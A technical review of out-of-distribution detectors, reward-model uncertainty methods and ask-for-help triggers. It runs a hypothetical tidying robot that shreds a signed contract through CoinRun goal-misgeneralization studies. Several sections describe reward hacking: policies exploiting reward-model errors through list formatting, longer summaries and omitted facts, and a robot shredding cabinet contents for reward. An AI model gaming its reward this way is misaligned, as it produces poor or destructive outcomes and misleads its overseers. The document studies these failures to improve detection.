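Smoke changes a picture's appearance, yet even the many-layer detector missed much of it, particularly when the smoke was moderate. With moderate smoke, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.237, so a smoky frame scored as more familiar than a clear one in about 76% of pairs. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the classifier's task was to name surgical instruments and that the smoke often filled other parts of the picture. They expect smoke would affect the features more if the task were to name organs, which it can obscure. By the same reasoning, a robot trained to judge sheets of paper might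 fail to flag smoke in the corridor, although nobody tested this.

The tissue benchmark also shows how hard it is to decide whether a change is one of meaning. The classifier had to tell dividing cells from lookalikes and from other tissue. Those labels arguably still apply to a different cell type, so what a pathologist might call a change of meaning may not be one for this task.

### Other training methods and other kinds of model

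Most of these comparisons used networks with standard training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet by different methods, such as mixing pairs of images or using deliberately misleading ones. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and near-OOD images were the hardest. The pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, much more than either did alone.

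Some detectors therefore have good reputations partly because researchers usually test them on the same network. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large features. It did nearly its best with the standard ResNet-50, but other training methods change the features that it clips. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the standard network's accuracy, then tended to decline slightly as accuracy rose further.

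Krumpl and colleagues also distinguished detectors that react to errors from detectors that react to novelty. MSP separated new classes from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified images with an AUROC of only 0.677. GRAM, which uses statistics from early and late layers, scored 0.897 in both cases. But GRAM was no better than chance at telling the network's correct answers from its mistakes, so it couldn't warn an agent about errors on familiar kinds of input. The study tested new classes and artificial images but not restyled versions of known classes, so it doesn't show whether the preference for style in ImageNet-OOD holds under other training methods. The strong effect of pairing is a reason to doubt that it holds equally under all of them.

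Gutbrod and colleagues also found that performance depended on the kind of data, with feature-based detectors generally doing better on medical images and logit-based ones doing better on ImageNet. They suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together.

There is less evidence on vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. Wang and colleagues found that training methods that were good at detecting new classes within a dataset were usually also good at detecting images from other datasets. CLIP, a vision-language model, followed this trend when they trained only a new output layer for it, but not when they used it unchanged or retrained it fully. This suggests that results from ordinary classifiers may not carry over to vision-language models, but it doesn't show whether CLIP is more sensitive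 to style or to meaning.

Changes of surface form can be hard to detect in text. In the RoBERTa test described earlier, MSP could barely separate two datasets with clearly different wording.

### The claim the evidence supports

For convolutional image classifiers trained on ImageNet, detectors that use logits or late features tend to give higher OOD scores to known objects in a very different style, such as sketches or paintings, than to ordinary photographs of new objects. The tendency is slight for MSP, and much of it comes from pictures the network misclassifies. It is stronger for distance-based detectors.

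Not every change of appearance is easier to detect than a change of meaning. Mild corruptions can be harder to detect than new classes, and a network can discard information about changes that don't matter for its task. These detectors also respond to meaning, since among ordinary photographs most of them are much better at flagging objects that are very different from the known ones. They most often miss new objects that are close in meaning to familiar ones, as a contract is to a draft.

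## Does a reward model know when it has never seen a state?

A reward model outputs a single number, which it learns from people's choices between two options. Like a classifier, it computes its output from features, so a detector built on those features will miss whatever they leave out. But a reward model has no classes, so some OOD scores for classifiers have no direct counterpart, and training on comparisons leaves gaps of its own. There is also less evidence about reward models, because researchers have mostly tested them for accuracy and calibration (whether options with a predicted preference of 80% win about 80% of the time), and rarely for whether they can detect a new state.

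### What comparisons leave undetermined

Distance-based scores are the easiest to adapt to reward models, because a developer can measure the Mahalanobis distance from the average of all training outcomes instead of from the average of each class.

The reward itself is a poor guide to familiarity, because comparisons don't determine its absolute level, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out. If r(x, y) is the reward for option y in situation x, then

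r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fits every comparison equally well, whatever value the constant C(x) takes in each situation. One reward model might score shredding at 10 and leaving the sheet at 0, while another gives 110 and 100. The two models predict exactly the same preference, but a developer who treated the gap between their scores as ensemble disagreement would conclude that the reward for shredding was almost unknown. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero, so that both models would give 5 and −5. The penalty acts only on situations in the training data, so the constants could still differ in a new office.

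For the same reason, a reward model gets no training signal from anything that both options in a comparison share. If people compare pairs of clips where the corridor is smoky in both or clear in both, the smoke cancels out, and the model can't learn that smoke is bad in itself, even from thousands of smoky clips. It can learn that smoke changes which action is best, but only if people compared options such as continuing to tidy and raising the alarm. The signature on the contract was a similar case, because it either never differed between the two options or never affected the choice.

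### Several rewards for one outcome

Developers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by computing several plausible rewards for the same outcome and measuring their spread. Training several complete reward models takes the most compute. *RewardUQ* compares four methods that take less, all of which start from a trained language model. A "head" here is a small network that turns features into a reward.

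| Method | Source of the different rewards | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads | 20 small networks on top of one unchanging language model | Shared |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 small sets of extra weights, spread through the language model | Different for each set |
| Dropout | 20 random choices of which features to switch off before the last layer | Shared, then thinned at random |
| Laplace approximation | A bell-shaped distribution over the weights of a single linear head | Shared |

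Each method gives an average reward and a spread u, and the interval extends β × u on either side of the average, where β is a fixed multiplier.

The Laplace approximation resembles Kristiadi and colleagues' treatment of a classifier's last layer, and its formula shows how learning from comparisons affects uncertainty. For an outcome with features z,

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

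The sum runs over the training comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected options. The parameter λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are close to zero. The full formula also weights each comparison, but *RewardUQ* omits this weighting to save computation. Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the features varied in training, whereas u depends on how much they differed within the pairs that people compared.

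Suppose one feature is 1 when the robot destroys a sheet and another is 1 when that sheet is signed. In training, 10,000 comparisons differed by 1 in the first feature, and none differed in the second. For shredding an unsigned draft, u is 0.01. For shredding a signed contract, it is about 32 if λ is 0.001. With the multiplier of 0.5 that *RewardUQ* uses for this method, the predicted reward for shredding the contract is 10 ± 16. That interval includes 0, the reward for leaving the sheet alone, so the method rightly treats the preference as uncertain. But if λ is 0.01, the interval shrinks to 10 ± 5 and the same prediction counts as confident. *RewardUQ* tried values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose among them by performance on other comparisons, but comparisons without signatures can't determine which value is right for signatures.

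The formula can also give the wrong answer when signatures are familiar. If people had made 10,000 comparisons between shredding drafts signed for practice and shredding unsigned ones, and had shown no preference, u for the contract would fall to 0.014. The method's output would then imply, with near certainty, that signatures don't matter.

A new carpet can cause the opposite error. If the network has a feature for carpet patterns and that feature never differed within a pair, the carpet widens the interval for every outcome in the new office. With λ at 0.001, a 10-point lead for shredding a draft would count as uncertain, although the carpet is the same whether or not the robot shreds the draft. Computing u from the difference between the two outcomes' features would remove this false alarm, because the carpet feature would cancel out. All three cases are inferences from the formula, and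 *RewardUQ* did not test them experimentally.

### Heads that share features cannot disagree about hidden novelty

The useful result for the contract required a feature for signatures. Without one, the same-features argument about detectors applies to reward heads too. Let z(x) be the shared features of an outcome x, and let head k predict the reward

r_k(x) = h_k(z(x))

If a new outcome has the same features as a familiar one, each head gives both outcomes the same reward, so the spread across heads is also the same. If five heads give shredding a draft a lead of 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2, they give the same five numbers for shredding a contract. Adding more heads, or training them on different samples of the comparisons, does not help.

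When the features differ slightly, the extra disagreement is also small. Suppose the heads are linear with weights w_k, and the new features are z + δ. The standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations, so

spread at (z + δ) ≤ spread at z + s × ‖δ‖

where s is the largest spread of the heads' weights in any direction and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. If s is 2 and the contract's features differ from a draft's by 0.1, the heads can disagree about the contract by at most 0.2 points more than they do about the draft. For nonlinear heads, the limit depends on how steeply their outputs change with the features.

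The Laplace approximation has the same weakness, since u depends only on z. The proof doesn't apply to the LoRA ensemble, because each set of extra weights produces its own features, and one of these sets of features might respond to a signature. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in a reward model to get a high score for poor work. In an earlier comparison that *UMM-RM* (2025) cites, LoRA ensembles resisted it better than linear heads on a shared network did, and their separate features may explain why.

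### Confident errors in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* tested how well the four methods' intervals separate right predictions from wrong ones. Its confident-false rate is the share of all comparisons that the model gets wrong although the two intervals don't overlap. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and gets 20 wrong, 4 of them confidently, its confident-false rate is 4%. To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* combines this rate (CF) with the confident-true rate (CT) and the overall accuracy (W):

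score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

In the example, the score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.37. At that accuracy, one additional confident error cancels the gain from about 2.3 additional confident right answers. The penalty is the same for every confident error, so shredding the contract would lower the score no more than shredding a page that somebody slightly preferred to keep.

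*RewardUQ* used three sets of training comparisons, UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The experiments started from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods need more computing power, so they were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

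The Laplace approximation came first in most settings, but several heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use a language model's features unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained to predict rewards, and did worse than LoRA and dropout when it hadn't. This fits the proof, because these methods can't recover information that the features lack. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models' greater overconfidence. Accuracy mostly rose or levelled off with size, and confident right answers rose faster than confident errors fell.

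These results don't show whether the methods detect novelty. The test comparisons came from RewardBench, a separate collection covering chat, safety and reasoning, so they probably differ somewhat from the training data. But *RewardUQ* doesn't call them OOD or measure how far they differ, and the starting models trained on 26 million comparisons may have been trained on similar questions. A confident error on RewardBench could come from a familiar but difficult question. To test whether the methods detect novelty, researchers would have to compare the intervals for new kinds of outcomes with those for familiar ones.

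### Why separately trained models make the same mistake

Separate reward models each have their own features, so the proof about heads doesn't apply to them. They can still share an error. Write the reward from model k as

r_k(x) = r*(x) + b(x) + e_k(x)

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all the models share, and e_k is an error of model k alone. The spread among the models depends only on e_k, because r* and b are the same for all of them. Averaging more models removes e_k and leaves b.

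Suppose five models score shredding the contract 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 points above leaving it, when people would rate shredding 50 points below. The models' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, but their average is wrong by 60. All five models learned from offices where every loose sheet was waste, so none of them saw evidence that could have revealed the error. Models can also share errors because their language models learned from the same text, or because similar networks continue the same trends beyond the data.

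The first of these causes was already a concern in 2022, when Gleave and Irving published *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. To build each ensemble, they copied one language model several times, gave each copy a new last layer, and trained every layer on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each copy used its own random half of the comparisons in every pass. To know the right answers exactly, they used a model trained on the full dataset as a stand-in for people, and measured how far each ensemble's predictions were from that model's.

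Disagreement among the models was only weakly related to error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 models to 0.36 with 42, and the higher figure explains about 13% of the variation in error. The predicted preferences were well calibrated overall, so good calibration on average doesn't guarantee that a model can identify its own mistakes. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because they all came from one language model. Because the correlation rose as models were added, they also suggested that thousands might be enough. More models would give a better estimate of the spread in predictions, but the spread still wouldn't include any error they all shared.

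Gleave and Irving also tested the models on summaries of news articles, which they treated as OOD. Their largest model agreed with people on 65.9% of the news comparisons and 64.8% of the Reddit ones, a difference well within the margin of error. So although the news articles looked different, they didn't make the model less accurate.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether more varied models would help. They trained five language models from scratch, each with a different random start and a different sample of text, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size. On familiar comparisons, the reward models' accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when used to pick the best of 16 responses, two reward models built on different language models chose different responses more than half the time. Fitting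 the familiar comparisons equally well did not fully determine how the models scored other responses.

Ensembles of reward models picked better Reddit summaries than single models did, and they did best when their members were built on different language models. Summaries picked by the largest single reward models beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five built on the same language model, and to 90% for an ensemble built on five different ones. A larger reward model trained on the same human choices judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate language model that hadn't seen those choices also favoured the ensembles over single models.

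Some errors survived even in the most varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chat assistants to maximise the predicted reward, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for them. The share rose with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Training against the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers and wrote less, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

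Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse options but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may continue a trend in the same wrong direction. Disagreement between members also isn't a simple measure of distance from the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment, with only three settings, in which disagreement rose even though the responses' features were closer to the training average.

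### The same meaning in new words

For image classifiers, researchers have compared changes of appearance with changes of meaning. The nearest equivalent for reward models is to change the wording of an answer while keeping its meaning, or to change its meaning while keeping its style. These tests measure whether the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, not whether its uncertainty rises, so they show where a detector would be needed but not how well one works.

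*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the wording and format of RewardBench questions and answers in 28 ways. The changes included adding spaces around punctuation, swapping letters to imitate typing errors, paraphrasing sentences, and translating text into Spanish and back. Most changes applied equally to the better and the worse answer, so the ranking should have stayed the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that typing errors and deleted words don't always preserve meaning perfectly.

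Wu and colleagues tested ten of the best reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, and all types of model lost accuracy. The original test was flawed because, in its mathematics questions, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always came after an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. The mathematics was unchanged, so the models had apparently relied partly on the format. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tested reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on the same set of changes, and cites large drops after minor edits as a reason to train for robustness.

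Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of a standard model, averaged over all the changes that apply to each type of question.

| Questions | Standard, original wording | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original wording | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
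| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new training made the model less sensitive to wording, even for kinds of changes not included in its training. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions, and the standard model was more accurate on safety questions even after their wording was changed. Giving similar texts similar scores could be a disadvantage when a small change in wording matters, as in a contract.

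### A new meaning in the same style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on small changes of meaning. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a version that wrongly said "entanglement" instead, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

If these are Bradley-Terry rewards, they imply a 50.2% chance that people prefer the right answer to the short wrong one, and a 54.5% chance that they prefer the long wrong answer to the right one. An agent choosing between these answers could tell from the probabilities that the reward model was uncertain. If the robot's reward model scores shredding the contract at 9.99 and shredding a draft at 10, the probabilities for which sheet to shred are also almost even. But the robot is choosing whether to shred the contract or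 leave it alone, and shredding it scores about 10 points higher, so the robot has no reason to ask.

For each of about 1,300 questions, Liu and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong answer in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and other formatting. For most questions, the same language model wrote both answers, so the reward model couldn't identify the right one by favouring the better writer. Each question gives nine comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes three groups of these comparisons: "easy", where the right answer has the more elaborate style; "normal", where the styles match; and "hard", where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

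Of the nearly 40 reward models, one of the strongest was right in 70.1% of all comparisons, but leading models were right in only 46.6% of the hard group, where style favoured the wrong answer. That is slightly worse than guessing. The image detectors made a similar error when they scored sketches of known objects as stranger than photographs of new ones. The reward model scores date from 2024, so they don't show how current models would do. The comparisons also didn't test semantic shift, which would involve something absent from training, because the wrong answers contained errors on familiar topics.

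### How optimisation finds the errors

So far the contract has turned up by chance, as one unusual sheet among many ordinary ones. But an agent that maximises predicted reward moves towards states with high predictions, and a prediction can be high because the outcome is good or because the reward model is wrong.

Suppose 64 possible responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 2.3 points on average. Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces this effect but does not remove the error its models share. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 1 and each model's individual error has a standard deviation of 2, the top response is overrated by about 5.2 points with a single model, 3.1 with five, and 2.3 with unlimited models. Disagreement among the models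 would not help detect the shared error, because it depends only on their individual errors, which are independent of the shared one.

Training a policy can move it much farther from familiar responses than picking the best of 64 responses does. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and also discourages useful changes. In their experiments, some policies' scores kept rising on the reward they were trained to maximise while falling on a larger reward model. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles built on different language models.

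A tidying robot could create new states in the same way. If every shredded sheet earns reward, the robot could empty the filing cabinets onto the floor and shred the contents. No robot did this in the training offices, so nobody could give feedback against it. The more freely the robot can search for reward, the less the states it reaches resemble its training data.

Researchers have recently tried to make policies avoid uncertain rewards. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data and found that their scores for the same answer, about who created Superman, varied widely. Some of this spread may be harmless, since comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward. They then simulated a choice among three options, the worst of which had the least reliable reward estimate. A policy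 that ignored the uncertainty did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that took it into account.

In tests with three language models, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method, and the true rewards of the uncertainty-aware policies varied less. For two of the language models, though, they had another model give a range of scores for each response and defined the true reward as the middle of that range. This definition made the predictions right on average. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes that errors average zero for every response, which rules out a shared error.

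Their formula shows what could happen if there is one. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each option by

e^(R / (βσ²))

where R is the predicted reward, σ² is its variance and β is a constant, set to 1 here. If shredding has a reward of 10 with a variance of 10, and leaving the sheet has a reward of 0, the odds of shredding rise by a factor of 2.7. The five separately trained models in the contract example have a variance of only 0.625, so the odds rise by a factor of nearly 9 million. With a fixed variance of 1 for every option, the factor would be about 22,000. Taking uncertainty into account would make the robot more likely to shred the contract, because the models agree on the wrong answer.

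*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in a training method that compares several responses to one prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the paper's example, someone asks for a brief tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, and a long one full of buzzwords gets 20, which raises the average of the four responses to 9. The good answer's normalized score is then −0.15 and the bad one's is +1.66, so training favours the bad one.

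Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range of likely rewards for each response. They use held-out data to widen or narrow the ranges until a chosen share, such as 90%, contain the true reward. Responses with wide ranges then count for less in training. They report better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. But that share is guaranteed for new responses only if they come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and training changes the distribution of responses. The ranges also reflect how much people's ratings varied for responses with similar features. If people always rated shredding a draft highly and the contract has the same features, the range for shredding the contract will be just as narrow.

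A penalty for uncertainty also changes which errors the policy finds. If training subtracts the reward models' disagreement from the reward, the highest scores go to outcomes that all the models overrate. Eisenstein and colleagues tested subtracting the standard deviation of five models' scores from their average. This usually did no better than the average alone, although it did slightly better with smaller models on Reddit summaries.

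## What happens when such scores decide whether an agent asks?

An agent that relies on an unreliable uncertainty score may not ask for help when it most needs it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several such scores in CoinRun, a video game in which agents readily learn the wrong goal. With the simplest scores, their agent mostly asked for help after it had run past the coin it was supposed to collect.

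### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path must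 be more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a policy without one, which excludes an agent that earns little reward because it moves at random.

The failure depends on how much the coin's position varied in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the result and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level could handle coins anywhere in it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. The tidying robot's training offices had no such exceptions.

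An agent that ignores the coin still often bumps into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In one level, the trained agent reached the end and kept jumping there with the coin behind it.

### An expert on call

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each step where its query trigger fired, it asked the expert for an action, rather than a preference, and took that action.

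The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise. It lost no points for asking, but Trinh and colleagues compared triggers at the same asking rate, the share of steps on which the agent asked, so they didn't have to decide how many points to deduct for each question.

Five triggers used the agent's own action probabilities. Two made the agent ask when its most probable action had a low probability or a low logit, two applied the same tests to the action it had drawn, and one made it ask when its probabilities were spread evenly over many actions. The trigger that uses the most probable action's probability is MSP, applied to actions instead of classes.

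Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using the original levels, so a trigger at the 20th percentile would fire on 20% of training steps. On the levels with moved coins, it fired on close to 20% of steps, and the match was similarly close at other percentiles. Overall, the agent was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as in the right place. If the match were exact at every threshold, the score's AUROC for distinguishing steps in the new levels from training steps would be 0.5, the same as chance. The score could still have changed sharply at a few moments with little effect on these percentages, because most of a level looks the same wherever the coin is.

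### Questions at the far wall

With each of the five triggers, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it came to the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent becomes unsure only when it reaches the wall and the level does not end.

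Asking late can still be useful in CoinRun, presumably because the expert can lead the agent back to the coin. The tidying robot would not benefit in the same way if it became unsure only after shredding the contract.

The rules of the game may make the problem worse. Suppose an agent crosses a level in 100 steps and then spends 900 steps at the wall until time runs out. If it can ask on 20% of steps, it has 200 questions. A trigger that reacts only to the wall uses all 200 after the agent has passed the coin, whereas an agent asking at random would use about 20 of them during the crossing.

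Trinh and colleagues next tried the anomaly detector Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. They gave one version the raw game image and another the features in the agent's penultimate layer. The feature version was clearly better than the action-based triggers, but the raw-image version was barely better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from the scenery.

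Neither detector beat an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step. That agent significantly outperformed the action-based triggers and roughly matched the detectors, especially the one using features. With the feature-based detector, the agent asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its questions and the appearance of the coin.

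They suspect that random asking does well because it brings help early, before the agent has made a mistake. It also gives the agent several chances to ask. If the coin is in view for ten steps and the agent asks at random on 10% of steps, it has a 65% chance of asking at least once in time. A trigger that computes nearly the same score for ten similar images will probably not fire on any of them.

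### When random asking finds more

An invented example shows how a detector can react to novelty and still do worse than chance. Suppose the tidying robot takes 10,000 steps in a new office. On 100 of them, it faces reward-relevant novelty, such as a contract. On another 1,000, something is new only in appearance, such as the carpet. The trigger fires on 8% of the reward-relevant steps, 80% of the steps where only the appearance is new, and 5% of the rest.

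| Kind of step | Steps | Flag rate | Questions from the trigger | Questions from random asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-relevant | 100 | 8% | 8 | 12.5 |
| New only in appearance | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 125.3 |
| Everything else | 8,900 | 5% | 445 | 1,115.2 |
| All steps | 10,000 | 12.53% | 1,253 | 1,253 |

With the trigger, the robot asks 8 useful questions and 1,245 unnecessary ones, and it misses 92 steps where it should have asked. If it asked the same number of questions at random, about 12.5 would be useful, over 50% more than with the trigger, and it would miss about 87.5 steps.

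The general rule follows from two products. Let n be the number of reward-relevant steps, f_rel the trigger's flag rate on those steps, and f_avg its flag rate averaged over all steps. The trigger produces n × f_rel useful questions. Random asking with the same budget flags every kind of step at the rate f_avg, so it produces n × f_avg. The trigger therefore beats random asking only if

f_rel > f_avg

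If some missed questions cost more than others, each reward-relevant step should count in proportion to the loss that an answer would prevent.

In the example, the trigger fires on 8% of reward-relevant steps and 5% of ordinary ones. In an office with no new carpet, it would fire on about 5% of all steps and beat random asking. The carpet raises this overall rate without improving detection of the contract. Once about 400 of the 10,000 steps are new only in appearance, the trigger does no better than random asking. A trigger that passes a test in familiar surroundings can therefore become worse than random asking after a redecoration, even though the trigger and the contracts are unchanged.

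### Triggers trained on the new levels

To test whether random asking did well only because nothing much better was possible, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two more triggers to choose between the agent's action and the expert's. They trained these triggers on the levels with moved coins, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

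The trigger that used the game image fired on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that used the agent's features fired on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. Trinh and colleagues found from the runs that this second trigger tended to fire near ledges, where the expert could decide how far to jump. Many coins in the training levels were on ledges, so asking for help there was a good strategy for an agent that couldn't recognise a coin.

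If only the steps with the coin present counted as reward-relevant, the budget rule would predict that the ledge trigger does worse than random asking. The trigger did much better than random asking, so help at a ledge must also have affected whether the agent got the coin. Anyone applying the rule to a real agent therefore has to count earlier steps as reward-relevant too if an answer there would change the outcome.

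The ledge trigger also shows that a trigger can perform well without detecting what matters. It learned a proxy that worked in its training levels, much as the agent had learned to run right. It would probably do worse if the coins weren't on ledges, though Trinh and colleagues didn't test this.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not capture the coin and that this limits every trigger built on them. If they are right, this is the same-features problem in an agent.

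The evidence that the features contain nothing about the coin is indirect, because a trigger can ignore information in its input. Ledges may have been easier to learn from than a weak signal about the coin. The asking rates also count against the claim, because if the features were statistically independent of the coin's presence, the trigger would have fired equally often with and without it. But the difference between 6.1% and 13.4% could come from the layout of the levels near the coin, even if no feature responds to the coin itself.

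A more direct test would be to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the agent's features whether the coin is present. The training images would come in pairs that differ only in whether the coin is there. Trinh and colleagues don't report such a test.

Langosco and colleagues studied an agent with a policy, which chose its actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward. The critic is the part of the agent most like a reward model, although it learned from the game's own reward and not from human comparisons. The researchers compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

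The critic and the policy had learned different wrong goals. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the policy ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. A trigger based on the critic could therefore miss errors in the policy, and vice versa.

Even if an agent's output doesn't respond to the coin, the coin may still be encoded somewhere inside the network. *Understanding RL Vision* examined another CoinRun agent and found a feature in the third of its five convolutional layers that the researchers labelled "Coin". Other layers were much harder to interpret. The critic's estimate of success once rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. If Trinh and colleagues' agent is similar, the coin could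 be encoded in a middle layer but only faintly, or not at all, in the penultimate layer they used. However, the two agents were trained separately and played different versions of the game.

In a related maze game, an agent can encode an object and still run past it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes still went to the corner, even though 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through its network tracked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement activity came from a maze with the cheese in the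 same place, the move changed in 11%.

The maze agent had more reason to track the cheese than the CoinRun agent had to track the coin. In training, the cheese could be on any square of a five-by-five region, while the coin was always beside the end wall, so an agent could find the coin by looking for the wall. The maze agent went to the cheese in most of the test mazes.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar gap in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two recent robot policies that follow written instructions. Linear probes identified the object named in the instruction with essentially perfect accuracy, even though the robots did not follow instructions reliably. This is limited evidence about the CoinRun agent, because the probes used the network's representation of an instruction that names the object, while the CoinRun agent receives no instruction naming the coin.

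So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Trinh and colleagues make. The features they used gave triggers little usable information about the coin, but nobody has shown that the whole network lacks it. If a middle layer of the tidying robot's network encodes signatures, a trigger that uses that layer could flag the contract, but if no layer encodes them, the trigger needs another source of information. The CoinRun results also come from one game and a policy trained with reinforcement learning, so applying them to a reward model is an inference.

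### Nineteen other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark, YRC-Bench, for testing when agents should hand control to an expert and when they should take it back. It covers 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty, set as a fraction of the average reward per step, and a method's final score averages its results over several penalty sizes.

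No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, so its success in CoinRun was not unique to that game.

Danesh and colleagues also trained triggers directly on the test environments, as in the earlier study. In 15 of 19 environments, triggers that could use the raw observations did better than those limited to the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to do a task by itself doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This fits the CoinRun results but doesn't show that the information is absent.

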